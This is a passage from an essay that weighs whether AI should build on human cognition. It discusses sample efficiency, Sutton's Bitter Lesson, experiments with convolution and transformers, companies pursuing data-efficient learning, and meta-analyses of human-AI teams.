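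Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive to see them all. Even a long and safe life provides less than a million hours of experience, so people need priors that point towards the right answers. A company training a machine can usually collect or simulate more data. Griffiths observes that this has often worked better than trying to design good priors, as Sutton argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

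People break large problems into small ones because each person has a single brain of fixed capacity. Fast solvers of the Rubik's cube start with a subgoal, such as completing one side, then apply memorised sequences, and they need about 50 moves. Researchers have used a great deal of computation to show that 20 moves are always enough. However, the shortest solutions have little structure for a person to learn, whereas the human method fits in a booklet. Griffiths therefore regards subgoals as a response to limited computation rather than a necessary part of intelligence. A machine with enough computation could plan all the way to the end.

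If a tiger kills a hunter, everything the hunter learned is lost unless he has told somebody. Language, teaching and institutions partly make up for this. A machine could send its data to another machine before it was destroyed, so losing the first machine would matter much less.

| Limit | How a machine can avoid it | Where a machine may still face it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Collect or simulate more experience | Sciences with little data, such as cosmology, and software that must adapt quickly to a new user |
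| Computation | Add processors | Urgent decisions, as in driving or medicine |
| Communication | Copy data or internal states between machines | Systems that have to remain separate |

On this account, people learn fast because their lives are short and their mistakes can do serious harm. Griffiths notes that information is worth more to a learner who will have more chances to use it, and copying a model multiplies those chances. Suppose an office worker could spend an hour testing a new method that has a one in ten chance of saving a minute every time she uses it. The expected saving is 0.1 minutes per use, so she would need 600 uses to recover the hour. If she does the job once a week, that takes more than 11 years. If 1,000 copies of a model each do the job once a week, the company can expect to recover the hour within the first week. It can therefore tolerate many failed experiments and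 has less need to learn a lot from each, although, as with the trainee accountants, this helps only when the copies need the same lesson.

The limits Griffiths describes explain why fast learning is useful, but they don't explain as well why people are so good at it. He says the same limits apply to all animals. A mouse lives about two years and can't copy its brain either, yet mice learn much less than people do. Without these limits, there is one less reason to want a machine that learns like a person, but their absence doesn't show how difficult such a machine would be to build.

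Some researchers draw nearly the opposite lesson, that the limits made natural intelligence good. *Less is More* (2025) proposes that scarce energy and a limited lifespan together pushed people towards economical ways of thinking, and that similar limits could improve AI. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) also recommends that designers use constraints as a resource. Its examples include chips with energy-saving features taken from the brain, and neural networks with built-in physical laws to keep their predictions realistic.

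A designer can impose a limit that the brain evolved under without copying the brain. The BabyLM challenge, for example, limits the number of words a model can train on, and its entrants still fall well short of children in some ways. A few years of competition are hardly comparable to millions of years of selection, but the results suggest that a limit encourages people to look for an efficient learner but doesn't ensure that they find one.

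### Asking why people have not already evolved that way

A designer needs a way to decide which features of the brain are worth keeping. Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary optimality challenge can help. This test for human enhancements is to ask why people haven't already evolved that way. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, compare it to the writer G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence until you know why it is there.

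"The Wisdom of Nature" gives three reasons why evolution might not have made a change that would improve humans. The trade-offs may have changed, people may value something that selection doesn't favor, or evolution may have been unable to produce the change. A craving for sugar and fat helped people survive when food was scarce, but it makes many people ill now that food is plentiful. Contraception can be an improvement even though it reduces the number of descendants. Living cells can't make a titanium skeleton, and selection may also be stuck at a local optimum or not have had enough time. If none of these reasons applies, the change probably has a hidden drawback. The paper recommends caution when nobody knows why a feature exists.

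The paper applies the test to people, but a designer can ask the same question about each way a machine would differ from a brain. The answer is different for memory, speed and sample efficiency.

Researchers who genetically engineered "Doogie" mice to remember better found that the mice were also more sensitive to pain, which Bostrom and colleagues think would have been a disadvantage in the wild. Anyone considering a memory drug should look for a similar drawback and decide whether the benefit outweighs it. A computer disk doesn't have that drawback, and evolution couldn't build one. Still, forgetting may do more than save space. Weight decay helped models trained on little text by discouraging them from memorising it. This reasoning therefore supports giving a machine perfect records to consult, but not necessarily making it learn from every detail in them.

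Speed is a simpler case. Bostrom and colleagues think that evolution probably couldn't have produced high-performance silicon chips, even if they would have been useful for thinking. They add that this is a relevant limit only if evolution also couldn't have achieved the same speed in another way. Evolution did speed up nerves by other means, including thicker fibres and an insulating layer called myelin. But thicker fibres need more space and energy, and the fastest human nerves still carry signals at only about 120 metres a second. Designers therefore have good reason to ignore the brain's speed limit, although faster thinking won't shorten the wait for outside events, such as a crop growing or a customer replying.

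A designer could make a machine more or less sample-efficient than people. The trade-offs have changed enough to justify slower learning in a model that learns from downloaded text and then runs as many copies. They have changed much less for a robot that breaks things when it makes mistakes, or for an assistant that has to learn one person's habits. For those machines, the test favours keeping whatever allows people to learn quickly.

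The company might instead want a machine that learns even faster than people. Evolution may not have produced such learners partly because their brains would need too much food, which is no obstacle for a machine with plenty of electricity. But another reason applies to computers as well as brains. Any learner that saves data by ruling out possibilities in advance may rule out the correct one. A learner with only eight rules to choose between learns quickly, but it will never find the correct rule if that rule isn't among the eight. Human priors may be a good compromise for the world people live in, and a designer who changes them should know which problems the machine will face.

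By this test, sleep is a part of the evolved design worth respecting. If its only purpose were to save energy, people with plenty of food could reasonably take a drug to sleep less. But sleep has other functions that scientists don't fully understand, so Bostrom and colleagues recommend caution. There is good evidence that one of them is strengthening memories, so an engineer who dismissed sleep as a biological limitation might leave out part of how people learn.

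The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan have criticised the test for assuming that evolved bodies are close to optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the test is meant to find ways in which they fall short, and that anyone who overestimates evolution will only get more false alarms. For an AI company, a false alarm could mean spending years imitating a useless feature. Passing the test is also weaker evidence for a machine than for a drug, because a drug changes one thing in a body that already works. A machine differs from a brain in nearly every respect, and good answers about each difference don't show that the machine will work as a whole.

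### Birds and aeroplanes

Flight is the usual example of engineers succeeding without copying nature. At a 2017 panel that Robitzski reported on, LeCun said, "You can get inspiration from biology, but you don't want to just copy it." Robitzski illustrates the point with Clément Ader, a French engineer who modelled his steam-powered aircraft on bats in the 1890s. Ader got off the ground but could barely control his machines.

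Kokotajlo uses flight to answer a common argument that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. He thinks this is almost no evidence, because evolution would produce such a brain even if a much simpler machine could do the same work. The reasoning follows the standard rule for updating beliefs:

new odds = old odds × P(*E* | simple) / P(*E* | complex)

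Here *E* is the observation that the brain is complex, efficient and mysterious. The "simple" hypothesis is that a large, plain neural network would be enough, and the "complex" hypothesis is that a machine needs something as intricate as a brain. If the chance of *E* is 95% under "simple" and 99% under "complex", someone who initially gave "simple" a 50% chance should lower that only to 49%.

His case depends on *E* being likely even if a simple design would work, and he gives several reasons to think so. A brain ten times as large would need about 200 watts, twice what the whole body uses at rest, so selection would favour clever ways to get the same ability from a small brain. A childhood ten times as long would provide more data but also a much greater risk of being eaten, so instincts are safer. And since selection tests millions of animals over millions of generations anyway, refining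 a design requires few extra resources. An engineer can avoid much of this refinement by using a bigger network and more training.

Engines provided the brute force in early aviation. Kokotajlo's research assistant collected figures on engines' power-to-weight ratios, which improved over time, and the first aeroplanes flew at about the point when engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but that engine power determined the decade in which it happened. He claims that a stronger engine makes a workable design easier to find, not that it would make any design fly.

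The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) gives a different history in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*. He thinks earlier inventors seemed to have enough engine power and that the Wright brothers succeeded because they learned to control an aircraft. Ader's difficulties support him. But the two accounts are partly compatible, since an aeroplane needs both power and control, and the Wrights solved the control problem within a few years.

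Brooks also points out that aircraft designers never stopped learning from birds. Bird flight influenced the Wrights in several ways, and he credits continued study of flying animals for the upturned wingtips on modern jets. He writes that "a little more bird would not be all bad." Whether an aeroplane is better than a bird depends on the job, since aeroplanes can carry people faster and further than birds fly but can't take off quietly from a garden and land in a tree.

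Brooks gives the example of a robot that cares for an elderly man at home. As the man's speech deteriorates, the robot has to learn how he gets around missing words, and Brooks doubts that it could learn this from a large collection of other people's speech. Today's language models are much better at interpreting vague requests than the systems of 2018, so this part of the job looks easier now. But the robot would still have to get to know one man from the limited time it spends with him, so the human ability to learn from few examples may be useful for this job.

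Kokotajlo accepts that sample efficiency could be an obstacle, but he wants to see it shown that AI can't transform the world without it and that engineers won't achieve it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training. He sketches the strongest argument he can for each claim. For the first, he argues that if a system took too long to learn to run a company or lead an army, the world would change before it was ready, and it would make damaging mistakes along the way. For the second, he notes that researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn from less data, and that larger networks help only somewhat.

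He calls this a good argument but isn't convinced. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft needed a bird's energy efficiency, or that control was too hard to solve, and both claims turned out to be wrong. Later evidence on AI is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that large models can learn some unfamiliar tasks in very few moves, which weakens the second half of the argument. But no model has yet learned a trade from several months of experience in one workplace, which is closer to running a company than learning a grid game is.

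### A theory of lift but no theory of intelligence

The comparison with flight fails in an important way. The Wright brothers had a formula for lift before they had a working aeroplane:

*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

*L* is the lift, *S* is the area of the wing, *V* is its speed through the air and *C* is a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. *k* is a constant for the pressure of moving air. When the brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small model wings. They also worked out that the accepted value of *k* was about 50% too high. The formula was good enough to design with before physicists had explained why wings produce lift.

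The Wrights could also tell from the lift equation which parts of a bird they didn't need. The equation has no terms for feathers or flapping, so a rigid wing with the right area, shape and speed would hold up an aeroplane, and an engine and a propeller could supply the speed.

Researchers have no agreed way to predict a machine's general intelligence from its design. The 2022 scaling law predicts a model's error on text, but not how many months a new design would take to learn accounting. Chollet's definition of intelligence offers a way to compare existing learners, but not to calculate how well a new design will learn. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* advises copying the brain's functions but not its machinery. That advice is sensible in principle, but following it requires telling the two apart. Nobody can yet say whether sleep, for example, is a function a learning machine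 needs or a biological detail it can do without.

Flight is also only one case. Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and would like to see a study of other inventions with a counterpart in nature. The examples that come to mind support both sides. Soil bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures, while factories do it at several hundred degrees and more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure. The factory method is crude and uses a lot of energy, but it supplies much of the world's fertiliser. But drug companies still get many antibiotics from moulds and bacteria, because making such complicated molecules from scratch is often harder than growing the organism.

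Antibiotics illustrate what the fourth premise recommends. A company can grow a mould without understanding every step of its chemistry, just as people might enhance a brain without knowing what makes it learn quickly. But a machine built from scratch has only the features that its designers choose or its training produces. Without a theory of which features are necessary, engineers have to build machines with and without a particular human feature and see which learn better.

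## Whether building human-like structure into machines has helped

Researchers have made many such comparisons, mostly with networks that recognise images or solve puzzles. The results show how well it has worked to build machines that learn the way people do, which is one meaning of "building on human cognition". Designers who take this approach supply part of the solution by hand, hoping the machine will need less experience to learn the rest.

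### The programme of Lake and colleagues

The best-known plan for building human-like structure into machines is *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman. They argued that the neural networks of the time mostly recognised patterns, while people build models of how the world works and use them to explain events and make plans.

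Lake and his colleagues wanted machines to have two kinds of knowledge that people show early in life. Intuitive physics includes the expectation that a leaning tower of blocks will fall, and intuitive psychology includes the understanding that someone who reaches for a cup probably wants it. Both overlap with Spelke's core knowledge, but Lake and his colleagues took no position on whether people are born with them. They claimed only that this knowledge makes later learning fast.

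The rest of the programme concerns how a machine should learn. It should form causal models, which describe how something came about. A causal model of a letter describes the pen strokes that produced it. The machine should also build new ideas from familiar parts, as someone who knows about wheels, motors and handlebars can understand a new kind of scooter at first sight. And it should learn to learn, so that practice on earlier tasks makes related ones quicker to learn.

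Lake and his colleagues used Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, to illustrate the problem. After hundreds of hours of play, DeepMind's 2015 system scored less than a tenth of the professional tester's score. They pointed out that a person who knows the game can switch immediately to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a few points. The system had learned which moves earn points, so it would have needed retraining for each new goal.

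### Learning a character from one example

Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had already published a working example in *Science* in 2015, a model that learns handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. They asked 20 people to draw each of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets and recorded the pen movements as well as the finished drawings.

The model works in three steps:

1. It studies drawings from 30 alphabets and learns general facts about handwriting, such as which strokes are common and where one stroke tends to join another.
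2. It sees one image of a new character and looks for sequences of strokes that could have produced it. Lake and his colleagues call such a sequence a program.
3. It sees a second drawing and decides which of 20 new characters it matches, by working out which character's program could most easily have produced it.

The second step uses Bayes' rule:

P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program)

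The last term is the prior from the first step. Many strange sequences of strokes could produce a given image, but the prior rules out most of them because they are unlike anything people write, so one example is often enough.

| Learner | Errors when choosing among 20 characters |
|---|---|
| People | 4.5% |
| The full model | 3.3% |
| The model without learning to learn | 11.0% |
| The model without composition from parts | 14.0% |
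| Convolutional network designed for this task | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |

The versions of the model with a part removed are the best evidence for the programme, because they show that the structure itself improved the score. The structure also meant the model needed less background data. When trained on drawings from only five alphabets, the model still had an error rate of about 4%, while the standard network's rose above 20%.

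However, people had built the knowledge that characters consist of strokes into the model, and it can't learn about anything else. Networks without that knowledge also caught up. In 2017 Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported an error rate of 1.5% with a network that compares two images by switching back and forth between them, though they trained it on an enlarged set of characters. Building in the knowledge of strokes therefore reduced the amount of data needed, but a network with more data could perform as well without it.

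### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that AI researchers have repeatedly built their knowledge of a problem into their systems, only to be overtaken by more general methods that can use far more computation. Building in knowledge helps at first and is satisfying to the researchers, but progress then levels off. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling price of computation. Adding human knowledge makes sense if computing power stays fixed, but much more becomes available within a few years.

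His first case is chess. Many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed when the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course 20 years later, though its programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

Entrants to a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that used more computation, and deep learning later relied on even more computation and even less human knowledge. In vision, researchers once programmed computers to look for edges or simple solid shapes. According to Sutton, modern networks keep only convolution and certain invariances, meaning that some changes to an image don't affect the answer.

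He concludes that designers should build in methods for discovering knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. The knowledge he would leave out includes simple ideas about space, objects and multiple agents, so his advice conflicts directly with giving machines intuitive physics and psychology.

The history is less clear-cut than the essay suggests. Search was decisive when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but it relied on a lot of human knowledge. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and evaluated them using around 8,000 features that its designers had chosen. Grandmasters also helped prepare its openings.

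Gary Marcus had made a similar point about Go in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a year before Sutton's essay. DeepMind had said that its program AlphaGo Zero mastered the game "without human knowledge". Marcus replied that some of what the program relied on didn't come from its own experience. Its designers had given it the rules and a method of searching through possible moves, and they had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of a position.

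The built-in search fits Sutton's argument, since he names search and learning as the two methods worth building in. The built-in rules are a better objection, but DeepMind soon weakened it. Its next program in this line, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of moves and played Go and chess about as well as the version that had the rules. MuZero still had a built-in search method, and its designers told it which moves were legal in the current position.

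The games also required an enormous amount of practice. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. This didn't matter for Go, because a computer can easily generate more games, but a robot can't easily get that much practice in someone's kitchen. Sutton's essay is about methods that make the best use of computation, whereas the first premise is about experience, and a method that makes the best use of computation can still need a great deal of experience to learn.

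Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved into the design of the networks and the choice of training data. His main example was convolution. Researchers have since built image networks without it, so it can also be used to test Sutton's claim.

### Image networks with and without convolution

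Convolution came partly from studies of animals. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge in one small part of the scene, while others respond to a similar edge anywhere in a slightly larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima modeled an artificial network on this arrangement, and LeCun later trained such networks to read handwritten digits.

A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the whole image. If the image is 100 by 100 pixels and the next layer is the same size, connecting every pixel to every unit would take 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, weights. A three-by-three filter has nine weights, which are used at every position. Once the network has learned to detect a whisker in the top left corner, it can detect one in the bottom right without any training examples from there.

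In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested how much this structure helps. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them somewhat like words in a sentence. It has to learn from data which patches are relevant to each other, including that neighbouring ones usually are. The researchers trained transformers and convolutional networks on different amounts of the same data. With 9 million images, a small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that took about as long to run, but with 90 million or more it did better.

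So the structure suggested by animal vision helped until the network had tens of millions of examples. The largest transformer, trained on about 300 million images, scored 88.6% on a standard test, while a large convolutional network trained on the same images scored 87.5%. Another convolutional network, trained by a different method, had already reached about 88.5%. The differences in accuracy were small, but the transformer needed about a quarter of the computation of the first convolutional network and an even smaller fraction of that of the second.

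Later work makes this look like weaker evidence against convolution. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images, and the networks performed as well as transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. Convolution no longer gave an advantage, but there is no sign here that it "inhibits further progress", as Sutton says built-in knowledge eventually does.

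Designers can also supply some of the same structure through training instead of the network's wiring. Also in 2020, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a transformer to about 82% accuracy on only 1.3 million images, partly by showing it cropped and distorted copies of each one. A network that gets the same label for a dog on the left and a dog on the right can learn that position doesn't matter. The researchers who compared transformers with newly hatched chicks did something similar, using images close together in time.

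*Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, a 2025 study from Johns Hopkins University in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, examined what a network's wiring contributes before any training. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner compared several kinds of network with random weights, measuring how well each network's responses to pictures predicted the brain activity recorded from monkeys and people looking at them.

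Widening the untrained networks, so that they computed more random features of each image, helped the convolutional ones a great deal but did little for transformers or fully connected networks. The convolutional networks also had to pool information from neighbouring positions as they processed the image. Kazemian and colleagues conclude that convolution resembles the constraints on biological vision closely enough for many features of the brain's responses to appear before learning.

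This is good evidence that convolution captures something real about brains, but less direct evidence that it makes a network learn better. The researchers still had to fit a formula linking each network to the recordings, and a network can resemble the visual cortex without being able to name what is in a picture. But the finding fits with convolutional networks' advantage when data is limited, and with the chick study, in which untrained convolutional networks already recognised objects better than chance.

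### What produced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score

Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, borrowed from the brain more openly in their Hierarchical Reasoning Model, released in June 2025. They gave it two linked modules, a slow one intended for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed steps, and compared this to the way brain regions work at different speeds.

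The model had only 27 million parameters and no pre-training on text, and its designers said that it learned from about 1,000 examples. They reported that it scored 40.3% on the first version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, higher than some much larger language models. If the brain-like design had produced that score, the result would have strongly supported copying brains.

When ARC Prize tested the model that August, the model scored 32% on puzzles the company had not seen, which was still impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder second version of ARC. The foundation then changed one component at a time. When it replaced the slow and fast modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size and kept everything else the same, the score stayed within about five percentage points, so the two modules contributed little.

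Most of the gain came from refinement, in which the model repeatedly tries to improve its own answer. A single round of refinement added 13 points on the public puzzles, and using eight passes instead of one doubled the score. The training data also mattered. Before answering, the model trained on the solved examples from the test puzzles and many altered copies of them. When ARC Prize trained it on nothing else, it still scored 31% on the public puzzles, compared with 41% after the full training. It had mostly learned those particular puzzles rather than a general skill it could apply to new ones without more training.

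In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design further. She replaced the two modules with one tiny network, dropped the biological justification and kept the refinement. Her 7-million-parameter model scored 45% on the first version of ARC by her own measurements. Refinement is arguably human-like too, since people also check and revise their answers. But the two-module model's designers had credited the wrong part of it, and nobody could have known that from the score alone.

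### Composition through training

Lake later found that a machine could acquire one of his own ingredients, the ability to combine ideas systematically, without a special design. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that neural networks could not explain this ability in people. Someone who understands "skip", "twice" and "jump twice" also understands "skip twice", but networks often failed at such combinations.

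In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Lake and Marco Baroni tested people and a network on made-up languages. A participant might learn that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, and then have to work out that "wif fep" means three green circles. After seeing 14 examples, people interpreted new combinations correctly about 80% of the time.

The network was a standard transformer with no built-in rules for combining words. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own made-up grammar, so it could do well only by working out the rules from each task's examples. It scored about 82% on the test they had given people, and it made some of the same mistakes people did, such as assuming that each word stands for exactly one symbol. Wang's group at DeepMind had used the same outer loop and inner loop with its choice tasks.

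The result supports Lake's earlier claim that composition is valuable, but not the idea that engineers have to build it into the network's structure. Engineers do still have to know what they want the network to learn, since Lake and Baroni wrote the program that generated the grammars, and every grammar rewarded systematic combination.

The skill was also fairly narrow. On another test, the network failed every time it had to produce sequences longer than those it had practised. People had their own advantage, which was decades of experience with real language. The comparison shows that training can produce human-like composition on tasks close to the ones practised, but it doesn't show that the network learned this from as little experience as a child does.

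### Why Sutton still learns from animals

Sutton's rejection of built-in human knowledge is consistent with his claim that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. In his essay, he objects to building in what people have discovered. He wants to copy the process of discovery, and he thinks people share most of that process with other animals. The essay ends with the hope for "AI agents that can discover like we can".

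His own best-known method is an example. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning partly from psychologists' work on how animals come to expect food after a signal. In its simplest form, the learner corrects its predictions with this error:

error = reward + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, and after its opponent's reply the estimate falls to 40%. There is no reward yet, so the error is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The program can lower its estimate for the earlier position without waiting for the end of the game. The formula isn't specific to chess, so the same rule can be used for other games or for controlling a robot.

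In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this error. The neurons fire when juice arrives unexpectedly, stop responding to it once a light reliably predicts it, and go quiet if the light comes on but no juice follows. DeepMind's Atari system used a related rule. The original rule is probably the clearest case of an idea from animal learning that kept working as computers got faster, and Sutton could borrow it without knowing how an animal's brain is wired.

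Language models are a harder case for Sutton. He told Patel that they use massive computation, as his essay recommends, but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel asked why a developer couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle but said it had always turned out badly in practice. He guessed that this was because researchers become too attached to the knowledge they started with.

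That is a claim about researchers' habits, and a few cases from games and speech can't show that it will always hold. Developers have since greatly improved language models with reinforcement learning after pre-training, roughly as Patel proposed. Sutton could reply that these models' weights still don't change while people use them.

In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview about Oak Lab, Sutton gives another reason for learning from experience. He argues that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains many other minds. Whatever a machine knows in advance must therefore be a rough approximation, which it has to keep correcting for the part of the world it is in. Javed, his co-founder, gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Engineers could make artificial training data for it, but they would first have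 to become experts on echolocation. When the interviewer objects that some self-driving car companies have trained mainly in simulation, with good results, Javed replies that people had to keep repairing those simulations whenever they proved wrong.

Sutton's model of an animal leaves out a lot, such as a colt's inborn ability to walk and the steering subsystem that Byrnes describes. Sutton says in the interview that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that future robots won't have to start from nothing, because a company can copy a robot that has already learned. But the first robot would have no earlier one to copy, so it would need either a very long education or some of what animals inherit through evolution.

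### Laboratories aiming at human-like efficiency

Several new companies are trying to make machines learn from less data. Flapping Airplanes has the most explicit target, which is to make models 1,000 times as data-efficient as they are now (Bellan, Korosec and colleagues, 2026, *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is 'the floor, not the ceiling'*). The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Its founders are considering new training goals and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent.

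When the company calls the brain "the floor, not the ceiling", it treats human learning as proof of what is possible, not as a design to copy. It can therefore accept the first premise and still agree with much of the counterargument. But it estimates that even after a thousandfold improvement in data efficiency, its models would still need 100 to 1,000 times as much data as a person.

Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company plans to develop new learning algorithms and to start by automating its own research. These aims don't require the result to resemble a brain. Automating the search for better learning methods would fit Sutton's essay, which recommends that "our methods, not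 us" should search for good approximations.

These targets far exceed the savings researchers have measured. The fivefold reduction in data that Kim and colleagues estimated did not come from anything specifically human. They expect the saving to persist with more data, but that is an extrapolation.

Investors are still optimistic. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the company raised $1 billion in October 2026, when it had no product on sale. In *Taking Flight*, Index Ventures, one of the company's investors, explains that the founders wanted to be free to pursue radical ideas without committing to one technical path. Neither page reports a measured improvement in how much a model learns from a fixed amount of data.

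Some of the company's current work has little to do with human learning. Stanciuc reports that the company has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and that one founder thinks a 10% gain in performance per chip would be very valuable. Such a gain would make training cheaper but wouldn't reduce the number of examples a model needs.

Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, like a human brain. There is published research on the continual learning part of this aim. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn. They gave a network 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as a much simpler network with no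 middle layers. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with new random ones, and networks that used it kept learning well.

According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The 2024 experiments tested whether a network could still learn its two-thousandth task, but they didn't test whether it remembered the first. They also didn't show that it could learn any task from as few pictures as a person would need.

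## Extending human minds instead of building separate ones

Extending human minds avoids having to work out how people learn. Researchers have proposed it for almost as long as computers have existed, and their proposals range from better software to running a copy of someone's brain.

### Licklider and Engelbart

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his time on technical work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. In one case, he took several hours to convert the results of six experiments that had measured the same thing in different ways so that he could compare them, and then saw the answer in a few seconds.

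In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership between people and computers like the one between a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The computer would search, calculate and plot graphs. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and handle situations so rare that no one had programmed the computer for them. Rare situations suit a fast learner because they provide few examples to learn from.

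He didn't expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and cited an Air Force study group that expected them to do much military problem solving alone from about 1980. That left roughly 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, described his aim as "intelligence amplification", a term he credited to W. Ross Ashby. He treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as parts of one system and wanted to redesign whatever could be changed, without trying to raise anyone's native intelligence. To see how much tools matter, his team tied a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, and anyone in a hurry had to write larger. Engelbart thought that if people had only ever had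 such pencils, they would have kept records very differently, and their governments and commerce would have developed differently too.

He called these aids a superstructure built on the natural structure that evolution had produced, which is close to the original argument's conclusion. He attributed the extra intelligence to the trained person and the tools together, which also fits Henrich's account of culture. This approach keeps the whole evolved learner, but the aids can help only through that person's senses, hands and attention.

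### People working with AI

People now work with AI much as Licklider imagined, and researchers have often measured how well they do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

They measured augmentation, where the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy, where the pair does better than the better of the two partners working alone. Synergy is the harder test and the more relevant one, because if the AI would do better by itself, there is no performance reason to include the person. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. They later repeated the exercise for generative AI, which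 includes language models and programs that make images, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026).

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | – |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | – |

Two tasks from one of the older experiments illustrate the pattern. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When looking for fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In nearly all the experiments, the person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while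 people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments mostly involved older systems that sort things into categories. The 2026 analysis covers 420 papers on newer systems, but only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

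In the experiments that included a test of the AI working alone, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs beat people working alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, a pair that beats the person alone has achieved synergy, meaning it outperforms both partners working separately. So the gain people brought to the pair in the 2024 analysis may have shrunk or disappeared with generative AI.

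The advantage of combining people with machines can be temporary, as it was in chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing.

The case for this kind of extension therefore depends on people staying better than AI at some part of the work. That part could plausibly be learning quickly on the job, but people could lose that advantage too, as they did within six months on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

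Fast learning could also help people work with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people had one session of about 30 trials and were never told which answers were right, so they had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable, however quickly they could learn.

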